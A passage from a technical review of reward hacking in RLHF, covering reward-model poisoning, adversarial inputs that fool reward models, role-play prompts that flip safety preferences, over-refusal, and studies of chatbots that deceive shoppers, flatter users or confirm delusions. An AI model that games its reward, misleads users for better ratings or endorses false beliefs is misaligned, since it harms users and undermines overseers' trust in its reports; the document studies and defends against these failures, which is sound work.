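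Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee a good policy either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward. But errors are probably not independent of quality. In one of their examples, scores are correct on average at every level of quality, but noisy for mediocre replies and exact for very good and very bad ones. Replies with extremely high scores are then almost all mediocre, because only noise produces such scores. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.

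Heavy tails may matter more when the reward comes from events in the world instead of a reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an informal account of the theorem, gives the example of an agent trained to maximise its expected wealth, for which a tiny chance of hacking its bank account could outweigh everything else. It proposes either keeping the reward within fixed limits or capping how much more probable any action may become. With a tenfold cap, the overrated reply would add only 0.01 points to the average score. Kwa and colleagues point out that fixed limits can also do harm, because a trading agent with a capped reward has no reason to avoid very large losses.

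### A penalty that does register rare replies

A different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence, responds strongly to replies that were once very rare. It is the average, over the starting policy's replies, of

(new probability/old probability − 1)².

The chi-squared divergence is about 100 for the policy that gives the overrated reply 1% of the time, but only about 0.33 for a policy that chooses the better of two replies. The chi-squared divergence would also be about 100 in every row of the table above, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

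Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base both a definition of reward hacking and a remedy on this measure. They observe that people choose a proxy because it correlates with the true reward in ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulation, higher average speed usually means shorter journeys. They therefore require a proxy to have a positive correlation, ρ, with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. In the simulation, self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely, and the correlation broke down.

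Their theorem limits how far this can go. Let G be the rise in average proxy score and T the rise in average true reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy, and let D be the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Then

T ≥ (G − √(1 − ρ²) · D)/ρ.

The proof splits the proxy into ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error uncorrelated with the true reward. A policy at distance D can move the average of any quantity by at most D standard deviations, by a standard inequality. So the error can account for at most √(1 − ρ²) · D of the gain in the proxy, and the rest must come from the true reward.

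Suppose that, apart from the overrated reply, the proxy and true reward are identical and have a standard deviation of 1. The overrated reply doubles the variance of the proxy and lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.71. At 1%, it raises the proxy by about 7.1 standard deviations, and the penalty term is also about 7.1. The bound is therefore zero, which is correct if the overrated reply is of average quality. A policy trained on the right-hand side of the formula would gain nothing from the reply.

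This calculation assumes that the developer knows ρ. A sample of 10,000 replies from the base policy has only a 1% chance of containing the overrated reply. If the sample missed that reply, the measured correlation would be 1 and the recommended penalty would be zero. The formula handles rare errors well once someone knows about them, but estimating ρ from ordinary samples has the same coverage problem as before.

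Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the states a policy visits as well as to its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives one reply per prompt, this penalty is equivalent to one on actions alone. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method.

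| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

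Most of the improvement in glucose control came from including the visited states in the penalty, since a KL penalty on states and actions reached −48.9, almost as good as chi-squared. In the language-model test, which used a gold reward model, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, less than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues also picked the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a developer usually can't do.

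### Training against the worst plausible true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but treat the true reward as an opponent. They consider every reward function that has correlation ρ with the proxy under the base policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The worst case has an exact formula:

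T ≥ ρG − √(1 − ρ²) · √(D² − G²).

This time the proof divides the true reward into a part proportional to the proxy and a part uncorrelated with it. The first part rises by ρG. The proxy accounts for G of the policy's total movement D, which leaves √(D² − G²) for the opponent to exploit.

The new bound is never lower than the one from Laidlaw and colleagues. Take best-of-n sampling with normally distributed proxy scores and ρ = 0.71. For the better of two replies, the older formula guarantees a rise in true reward of 0.22 standard deviations, and the newer one guarantees 0.31. But a little algebra shows that both bounds are above zero for exactly the same policies, those with

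G/D > √(1 − ρ²).

This is also Karwowski and colleagues' condition for continuing to train, with the angle θ measured from the base policy and ρ equal to cos θ. Under the same assumption of normal scores, the correlation must exceed 0.21 for the better of two replies, 0.67 for the best of ten and 0.93 for the best of a hundred. Developers who sample a hundred replies would therefore need a very good reward model for either theorem to guarantee any improvement.

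Liu and colleagues tested their method, Max-Min, in the same five environments. It had the highest worst-case reward, and its true reward was competitive with the earlier method's. The first result follows partly from the design, since Max-Min trains directly on the worst-case reward. A more informative test used 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulations. Max-Min had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, though the methods became harder to tell apart as the correlation fell. In the language-model environment, an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly and had a lower worst-case reward than Max-Min.

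A variant assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and journey time. This assumption rules out implausible reward functions and shows which features a policy is most vulnerable to. The variant did best when the true reward used the features it was given, but its advantage shrank when the true reward depended on other features.

Coverage remains the weak point, because if the base policy never visits some state, the correlation does not limit the true reward there, and the worst case is infinitely bad. Liu and colleagues left such cases out of the worst-case scores and reported separately how often each policy reached them. Both methods also need the ratio of new to old probabilities, which they estimate in these environments with a second neural network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The earlier method trained this network too little,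 so its policies still strayed into states the base policy rarely visited. Longer training reduced this. But in the paper's error bound, the part due to limited samples shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as many. There is also no principled way yet to choose ρ. The researchers tried several values and selected ones ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose control.

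### Policies that are far from optimal

Many of these results concern the best policy for some objective, or show only that a bad policy exists, and real training may never reach either. A policy has to produce the overrated reply before reinforcement learning can reward it. A run that samples 100,000 replies from the starting policy has about a 10% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million reply, and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing the one-in-10-billion reply in the earlier table. Kwa and colleagues note that their low-KL policies are only one family among many with high scores. They think training is more likely to raise both the score and the KL divergence, in which case the true reward may still improve.

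But these odds are calculated as if the replies were unrelated. A language model that gets a higher score for a slightly effusive reply also becomes more likely to write a very effusive one, so training can approach an extreme reply through a series of common ones. The theorems don't measure how easily this happens, because they treat each reply or state as a separate item with its own probability. Skalse and colleagues suggest measuring hackability by the policies that training is likely to encounter, which would require a realistic model of how training changes the policy. The odds also don't apply when someone searches for an overrated reply directly instead of waiting for the policy to produce it.

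## What happens when inputs are chosen to mislead the score?

When someone searches for a reward model's mistakes, even a highly ranked model can score the worse response higher in most test cases. The misleading input may come from a user who disguises a harmful request, a rater whose feedback enters later training, or a program that searches for responses that score higher than they should.

### Disguised requests and needless refusals

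A reward model receives users' prompts when it picks among an assistant's replies, and again if developers reuse logged conversations for training. If a user hides a harmful request inside a role-play story, the reward model should still score a refusal above a harmful answer. But Wu and colleagues took role-play texts from a public collection aimed at GPT-4, and one of them made a large reward model score the harmful answer higher in most pairs.

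Developers can't solve this by rewarding every refusal, because the policy would then refuse harmless questions too, which is called over-refusal. Public tests cover both mistakes. *RewardBench* (2024) has 154 pairs in which the refusal should score higher and 250 in which the prompt only sounds dangerous and the helpful reply should score higher. *RM-Bench* (2024) gives a question about killing an enemy in a video game as an example of a prompt that only sounds dangerous.

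A reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100% on the first RewardBench set, 0% on the second and 38% on the two combined. One that never preferred refusals would score 62% on the two combined, so developers need to look at the two results separately. The sets are also small. If a model gets 90% of the 154 refusal pairs right, the margin of error is almost 5 percentage points. With the 284 such pairs in RM-Bench, it would be 3.5 points.

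Both tests compare only refusing and helping, but an assistant can also give a partial answer, with general information that nobody could act on. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared partial answers with full answers, flat refusals, refusals with reasons, and redirection to a safer topic. Five reward models and a GPT-4o judge scored all of these responses. The study used 45 prompts that looked harmless and 440 that looked harmful, each with no stated motive, a benign one and a malicious one.

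For the harmless-looking prompts, adding a malicious motive shifted most of the models from preferring full and partial answers to preferring refusals. For the harmful-looking prompts, two models ranked the full answer first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower. Assistants trained on different reward models could therefore behave in opposite ways on the same request.

A user with bad intentions is unlikely to announce them. If that user claims a benign motive, the reward model receives the same text as it would from an honest user and has to give the same ranking. A partial answer is a sensible compromise in such cases. The study's 480 participants, who rated 3,840 responses, also preferred partial answers to any kind of refusal. But the reward models often ranked partial answers below all the refusals.

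User ratings would not be a safe replacement for the reward models' scores. Participants liked full answers best even when the researchers had asked them to role-play a malicious motive, so a reward model trained on their ratings would learn to favour compliance.

Developers can also score refusals separately. On harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages a reward model's score with GPT-5-mini's grade of how strongly the reply refuses. This requires knowing which prompts are harmless, but a disguised prompt is written to hide whether it is harmless.

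### Feedback meant to mislead

A rater can corrupt a reward model by giving false labels. The damage depends heavily on which labels are false, as well as how many. *SAFER* (2025) reversed between 0.5% and 5% of the labels in a preference dataset and retrained two reward models. Reversing labels at random had little effect. The table shows accuracy when the researchers instead used reward scores to choose which pairs' labels to reverse.

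| Labels reversed | Safety accuracy (two models) | Chat accuracy (two models) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% and 93% | 89% and 87% |
| 1% | 86% and 93% | 80% and 82% |
| 2.5% | 82% and 88% | 64% and 69% |
| 5% | 78% and 81% | 58% and 54% |

Randomly reversed labels do little harm because they are spread thinly over the whole dataset. If raters reverse a random 5% of the labels, a response that people prefer 80% of the time will appear to win 77% of the time. The reward model is slightly less confident but still ranks the responses correctly. If the dataset has 10,000 pairs and the same 5% of false labels all fall on one topic with 800 pairs, then 500 of that topic's labels (62.5%) are wrong, and the reward model learns the opposite of what people want there. Its accuracy on a clean test with the same mix of topics can fall by at most 8 points. For a topic with 50 pairs, about 31 false labels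 would have the same effect, and overall accuracy could fall by at most half a point.

Experiments with DPO show that this kind of damage can go unnoticed. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs in a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, so that the preferred reply expressed a negative view of AI that the user had not asked for. Two models learned to prefer such replies in nearly all the poisoned training pairs. On new prompts, the attack succeeded 30% of the time with one model and 7% with the other. Both models still improved on the ordinary benchmark, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have seen no problem.

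Longer training doesn't necessarily remove the effect of poisoned data. *DPOison-VL* (2026) trained an image-and-text model on data in which 8% of the pairs were poisoned. The attack remained effective through five passes over the data, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed high. Looking for one suspicious word may not help either. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark, PoisonBench, in which models often reacted to trigger variations that were absent from training.

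One hired labeler would rarely control 8% or 10% of a dataset, but a group of users might control that much of the data on a narrow topic if a developer trains on public feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on whether users of the Meta AI chatbot gave a reply a "Love" reaction. Its developers did little filtering and kept adversarial examples in the data. They also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which may limit the effect of false reactions.

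*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studies users who try to plant false claims through feedback. It counts a reply as poisoned if a language-model judge scores it 0.4 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge also checks for subtle signs such as suspicious framing. A stricter threshold would lower the success rate, so rates from different poisoning studies are hard to compare.

Feedback can mislead even when nobody intends it to. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, describes models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up. Their scores correlated well with those of the developers' preference reward model but were unsuitable as a target for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the models learned to reward flattery. The share of positive ratings also varied between kinds of conversation,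 such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict ratings from the kind of conversation without judging the reply. The developers now use these scores only as an extra signal for ranking candidate replies.

### Random inputs and searched-for inputs

A program can search for high-scoring responses without using false labels or disguised prompts. It proposes a response, gets its score, and uses that to choose what to try next. A reward model can do well on thousands of random strange inputs and still fail against such a search.

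Suppose a response has 20 positions, with 50 possible words for each, and the reward model wrongly adds a point for exactly one word at each position. A random response scores 0.4 on average, and a test on 1,000 random responses has only about a 4% chance of finding one that scores 5 or more. A search that tries all 50 words at one position, keeps the best, and moves to the next also requires scoring 1,000 responses, but it finds one that scores 20. Random sampling therefore measures the reward model's average error but not its worst case.

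The same difference appears in real reward models, which are far more complicated. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that a top-ranked reward model gave random gibberish low scores but rated gibberish optimised to score highly above reference answers written by GPT-5. Good average results on unusual text therefore don't show how a reward model performs in the worst case, which needs to be measured separately.

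Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for failures in readable replies. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write replies that the target reward model scores above an ordinary reply while a second reward model scores them very low. This disagreement suggests that the target has made a mistake. Four human annotators compared these replies with ordinary ones, without knowing which method had produced them, on about 50 pairs per method. Two language models also judged replies to 128 prompts. The table shows how often the judge preferred the reply that the target had scored lower.

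| Target reward model | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversarial replies may have fooled the language-model judges too, which could explain the 24%. The judges also had to give the same verdict whichever reply came first, so inconsistent verdicts counted against the attack. The human results have standard errors of five to six points for the two Nemotron models, and the largest model was not clearly safer than the 70-billion-parameter one.

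The three target reward models had different weaknesses. One overrated replies that only repeated the prompt, another tolerated nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the third gave high scores to replies without punctuation. Most replies that misled one model did not mislead the others.

For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary policies for three times as long as it took to get the best results. Human annotators judged that these policies fooled the three reward models in only 18% to 24% of cases. Many of the policies' replies were still good, with small quirks such as too much formatting. A reward model that holds up in normal training may still have serious faults that a directed search would find.

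The search also helps explain when disagreement between reward models is informative. In a test with a gold model, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary replies (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among replies found by the search (−0.70). Penalising all disagreement during training would therefore mostly add noise, but very large disagreement is a useful warning. Adv-RM still can't find replies that both reward models overrate, because the models agree on them.

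### Training on the failures

Adversarial training turns these failures into labelled examples. Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial reply with an ordinary reply to the same prompt that had scored above average, and labelled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process, and after two rounds their attacks no longer succeeded.

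The method needs no new human labels, but it assumes that the adversarial reply is worse. Human evaluators judged that reply to be as good or better in up to about a fifth of pairs. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs also hurt the policies trained afterwards. The researchers suspect that the examples were too similar to one another and that the reward model overfitted to them.

They then trained policies against the new reward models, which had been trained with the adversarial examples. These policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional reward model. But in the experiment with a gold model, peak quality rose only slightly. The method would therefore mainly help developers who can't measure true quality and so don't know when to stop, because they could train for longer before the policy became worse than the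 starting model.

Accuracy on ordinary inputs changed little. On RewardBench, it rose from 83.3% to 84.0% overall, with a gain of 2.9 points on difficult conversations and a loss of 1.1 on easier ones. The researchers used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each model to keep, so these scores may be slightly too high. The larger drawback was computation, which tripled from 224 to 672 GPU-hours for the whole process.

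### Does protection carry over to new attacks?

Bukharin and colleagues showed that their reward model resisted a repeat of the search it had been trained against, but not that it would resist other kinds of attack. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested this broader resistance directly in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They studied reward models together with retrievers and rerankers, which find and order documents for a search engine. All of these models score text, so an attack has a clear definition of success, such as a rejected response outscoring the chosen one.

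Much of their training relies on one rule, that damaging a response should never raise its score. For a response y and its altered version ỹ, they add the penalty

w · max(0, r(x, ỹ) − r(x, y))²

to the usual loss, where w controls its strength. If the original scores 1.0 and the damaged version 1.4, the penalty is 0.16w. If the damaged version scores 0.3, there is no penalty. This differs from the paraphrase training described earlier, which pushes the two scores together in both directions.

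The researchers attacked a 3-billion-parameter reward model on 100 prompts, each with one good response and three rejected ones. All the models they compared had ranked these responses correctly before the attack. The first three attacks edit a rejected response to try to make it outscore the good one, using typing-style errors, word swaps guided by the reward model's gradients, or plausible swaps proposed by another language model. The last attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the good response and succeeds if the score rises at all. The table shows success rates for several kinds of training, and its final column shows average accuracy on two ordinary tests.

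| Training | Typing-style edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Typing-style edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% | 62.7% |
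| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

Protection carried over best between similar attacks. Training on gradient-guided swaps also helped against typing-style edits, but did little against inserted sentences. Training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated the vulnerability to them and helped somewhat against typing-style edits, but in rerankers it made those edits slightly more successful. Combined training, which left out paraphrases but included small shifts in the model's internal representation of each word, gave the broadest protection.

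No training method lowered the success rate of plausible swaps much, although the combined one raised the average number of edits from 49 to 83, with a failed search counted as 512. Some of these successes may not be mistakes by the reward model, because swapping words can change what a response says and might correct an error in it. The searches were also very thorough, with up to 131,000 candidates for each response. Tamber and colleagues found that the same models looked much more robust against smaller searches, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how large the search was.

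For reward models, adversarial training had little effect on ordinary accuracy, with changes ranging from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 0.6. That is a fairer summary of these results than the claim in the paper's abstract that adversarial training can improve effectiveness as well as robustness.

The researchers also trained policies with 8 billion parameters and had Gemini 3 Flash compare their answers on 1,774 prompts. With a weak KL penalty, the policy trained on the combined reward model won 46.3% of comparisons with the policy trained on the standard one and lost 42.6%. With a penalty twice as strong, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. It also stayed closer to the starting policy. These gains are modest. A more heavily protected reward model produced an equally good policy even though it fitted ordinary preference pairs worse than the standard reward model did, so a test on ordinary pairs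 would not have shown its advantage in training.

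## What do raters miss when they judge before the consequences appear?

People who rate a response immediately have to guess its consequences, such as whether a recommended product will work, and the response can influence their guess. Training on their ratings therefore rewards responses that make people expect a good outcome, even when a bad one follows. This can happen without anyone attacking the reward model.

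### Foresight and hindsight value

Suppose a customer wants a television with a certain feature. The listing doesn't mention it, and 30% of such televisions have it. Buying is worth 1 if the television has the feature and −1 if it doesn't, and not buying is worth 0. A chatbot falsely claims to know that the television has the feature. The customer, now 90% sure, buys it.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing such a conversation. The foresight value is the average outcome according to what the customer believes when the conversation ends. The hindsight value is the average outcome according to a separate model of the world, which the conversation can't influence. Both assume that the customer acts on the chatbot's advice. If the separate model correctly puts the chance of the feature at 30%,

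foresight value = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

hindsight value = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4.

An honest chatbot would say that the listing doesn't mention the feature, and the customer would leave without buying, which is worth 0 on both measures. A rater who judges by foresight prefers the false assurance, although it leaves customers worse off on average. The incentive also grows with the customer's confidence. If the customer believes with probability b that the feature is there, the foresight value of buying is 2b − 1, so each percentage point of belief adds 0.02, whether or not the feature is there.

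Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would choose the false assurance about 69% of the time before learning the facts and about 41% of the time afterwards. The second figure is still as high as 41% because the television happens to have the feature in 30% of cases, and raters then usually prefer the purchase.

In earlier work on a related problem, Lang and colleagues showed in 2024 that when raters can't fully observe what an assistant does, RLHF can reward it for withholding information that would lower its rating. Liang and colleagues also cite two other 2024 papers as evidence of reward hacking in language models: *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen and colleagues and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by Williams and colleagues. The paper by Liang and colleagues is about mistaken predictions, where the harm comes from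 what people do after the conversation.

### Rating after a simulated outcome

Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), moves the rating to a later point and leaves the rest of RLHF as it was. It works in four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to a customer, who then decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A world model, which is a language model that predicts what happens next, simulates the result of that decision.
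3. A rater who knows both the conversation and the result compares the service with that of another store.
4. These comparisons train a reward model for reinforcement learning, or train the chatbot directly through DPO.

Simulating the outcome avoids waiting for it or exposing real people to bad advice. In the main experiments, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters acted as customer, rater and world model, and produced 10,000 comparisons for training. The table shows the results for a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

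| Training method | When the rater judges | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A customer scores −1 only by buying a product that lacks the required feature, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought one. Nearly all of them were satisfied. With early ratings, reinforcement learning did significantly more damage than DPO.

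The researchers trained the chatbots only on shopping conversations, but the effects also carried over to other tasks. HaluEval is a public test of how well a model recognises made-up statements. On its question-answering part, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate ratings and 58% after training with hindsight.

### Two hundred human customers

Language models filled every role in these experiments, so Liang and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people. Each participant received a shopping task, asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted returns as regret.

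| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most to developers. The two chatbots differed greatly in how well they served customers, but their immediate ratings differed by only 0.05 points, which could easily be due to chance. A developer comparing them on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

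The study did not closely reproduce real shopping. Participants spent none of their own money, the researchers had written the requirements and generated the chatbots' replies in advance, and the session took about five minutes. Someone who discovers a missing feature after a week with a new television might react more strongly than the participants did, or might not care.

A separate study checked whether the simulated customers behaved like people. In ten scenarios with 30 participants each, the language model chose the same store as the majority of participants every time, and its purchases matched theirs in 95% of cases. Matching the majority's store choice in all ten scenarios is encouraging, but it would happen about 11% of the time if the true rate of agreement were 80%.

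### What if the simulation is wrong?

RLHS replaces the customer's prediction with a language model's, which can also be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that the two kinds of mistake have different effects. If the world model gives the feature a probability of w, the hindsight value of buying is 2w − 1. A wrong w can still reward the wrong purchase. At w = 0.6, for example, the value is 0.2 when it should be −0.4. But as long as the conversation stays out of the world model's prompt, the chatbot can't raise w by making bolder claims, so training doesn't reward exaggeration.

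They tested this by using the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model as the world model. Its simulations were less accurate, but reinforcement learning still produced a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger world model and −0.71 without hindsight. This result supports the argument in the case of shopping, where the outcome is a simple fact about a product. The effects of advice about a marriage or a career are much harder to simulate, and a world model with the same misconceptions as the chatbot would simulate good outcomes for advice based on them. The paper acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture outcomes that unfold in several stages.

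Raters also see only the outcomes shown in the simulation. In one failed case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and found that it met the requirement. On the paper's measure this purchase scores 0.81, the ratio of the two prices, and the customer can't know that the other dishwasher would have scored 1. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight. They also tested a version that gives raters complete information, which is rarely available in practice.

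Even an accurate simulation can mislead raters who see only one outcome at a time. Suppose a purchase is worth 1 in 95% of cases and −50 in the other 5%, for an average of −1.55. A rater who sees a single outcome will choose the purchase over leaving the shop about 69% of the time. The rare disaster counts as one lost comparison, however severe it is, so a reward model trained on these comparisons will recommend the purchase. Showing raters many outcomes at once, or their average, would avoid this.

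Finally, raters have to see far enough ahead. Suppose each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the one before. Liang and colleagues prove that if raters see N steps of consequences, the estimated difference between two policies is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward)/(1 − γ).

With daily steps, rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is about 146 after a month and falls below 0.1 only after two years. This is a worst case, since most effects of buying a television appear much sooner, but a month of hindsight guarantees very little for advice with slow consequences.

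### Why training makes models more agreeable

Raters may also favour a reply because it agrees with the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse the user's beliefs even when they are wrong. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its assistant overly flattering. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that sycophancy is not a rare edge case. OpenAI blamed training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals, in an account cited by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

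Shapira and colleagues work out when training increases sycophancy. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting policy's replies that agree with it. Recall that under a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy reweights each reply by e^(r/β), where r is its score. Let m₁ be the average of this factor among replies that agree with the user, and m₀ the average among replies that correct the user. After training, the share of replies that agree is

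p·m₁/(p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀),

so agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

For example, suppose 20% of replies agree at the start and the reward model scores them all one point above the corrections. Training with β = 1 raises the share that agree to 40%, and training with β = 0.5 raises it to 65%. If only 1% agree at the start, because the language model already gives the correct facts a high probability, β = 1 raises the share to 2.7%.

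When optimisation is weak, only the average scores matter, and agreement increases if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. Stronger optimisation depends more on the highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 5% score 4, for an average of 0.2. Light optimisation (β = 4) reduces agreement from 20% to 17%, but stronger optimisation (β = 1) increases it to 25% because it heavily favours the few replies that score 4. A developer who tested only light optimisation would conclude that this reward model discourages sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling behaves similarly, since larger values of n also favour the highest-scoring replies.

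The paper then traces the scores back to the labelers. Consider every pair made up of one agreeing and one correcting reply, and let P be the probability that labelers prefer the agreeing one. The relevant measure of bias is the average of

log[P/(1 − P)].

If the labelers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, agreeing replies score higher on average exactly when this bias is positive. If the Bradley–Terry model fits only approximately, agreeing replies still score higher on average when the bias is positive and large enough to outweigh the error in the fit.

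This bias is different from how often agreeing replies win. Suppose labelers choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time, except that one agreeing reply in ten is so bad that they choose it only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies still win 54% of comparisons, but the bias is slightly negative (−0.09), and light optimisation would reduce agreement.

Labelers might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Given the second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that sycophancy will be worse when people rate replies to their own prompts, as happens when a developer trains on user ratings.

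The researchers did test whether real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and had a language model write 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, so these models have no general preference for agreement. As the theory predicts, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts as n grew, and less common on the others. Because the researchers had instructed the language model to agree or to correct, the replies may differ from spontaneous ones in quality as well as in stance.

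### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty from the score of every reply that agrees with a false belief. The penalty for a given prompt is

λ = β log(m₁/m₀)

when m₁ is larger than m₀, and zero otherwise. In the first example above, with β = 1, the penalty is one point. It cancels the agreeing replies' advantage and leaves 20% of replies agreeing, as before training. The paper proves that among all policies that don't increase agreement, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. It therefore keeps as much as possible of what the model learned from the reward, at least on this measure.

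The penalty doesn't make the model less sycophantic than it was before training. To apply it, developers also need to know which prompts contain a false belief and have a detector for replies that endorse it. Users often imply their beliefs instead of stating them, and a reply can endorse a belief through what it leaves out. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

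Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. They haven't tested the correction, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. Nobody seems to have measured whether the exact penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

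### How users rate conversations that could harm them

Many people ask chatbots about matters that, unlike shopping experiments and factual questions, have no known answers. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and McCain, both then at Anthropic, and their colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that aren't their own, or act against their own values. They call this disempowerment potential, and a language model graded it as none, mild, moderate or severe in each conversation.

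The most common severe kind was reality distortion, in which the chatbot confirms a delusion or presents invented information as fact. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. Typically, users said they were being followed or had a divine mission, and Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy". Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

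Potential for harm doesn't always lead to harm. A doctor has great power over what patients believe about their health, and most patients benefit from it. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a difficult message may be entirely happy with the result. So the researchers also counted conversations with signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the chatbot had written. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%.

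These figures probably understate the harm, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot, and people who come to believe something false don't know it. The grading is also imprecise. More than 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a grade within that margin could still label a moderate case severe.

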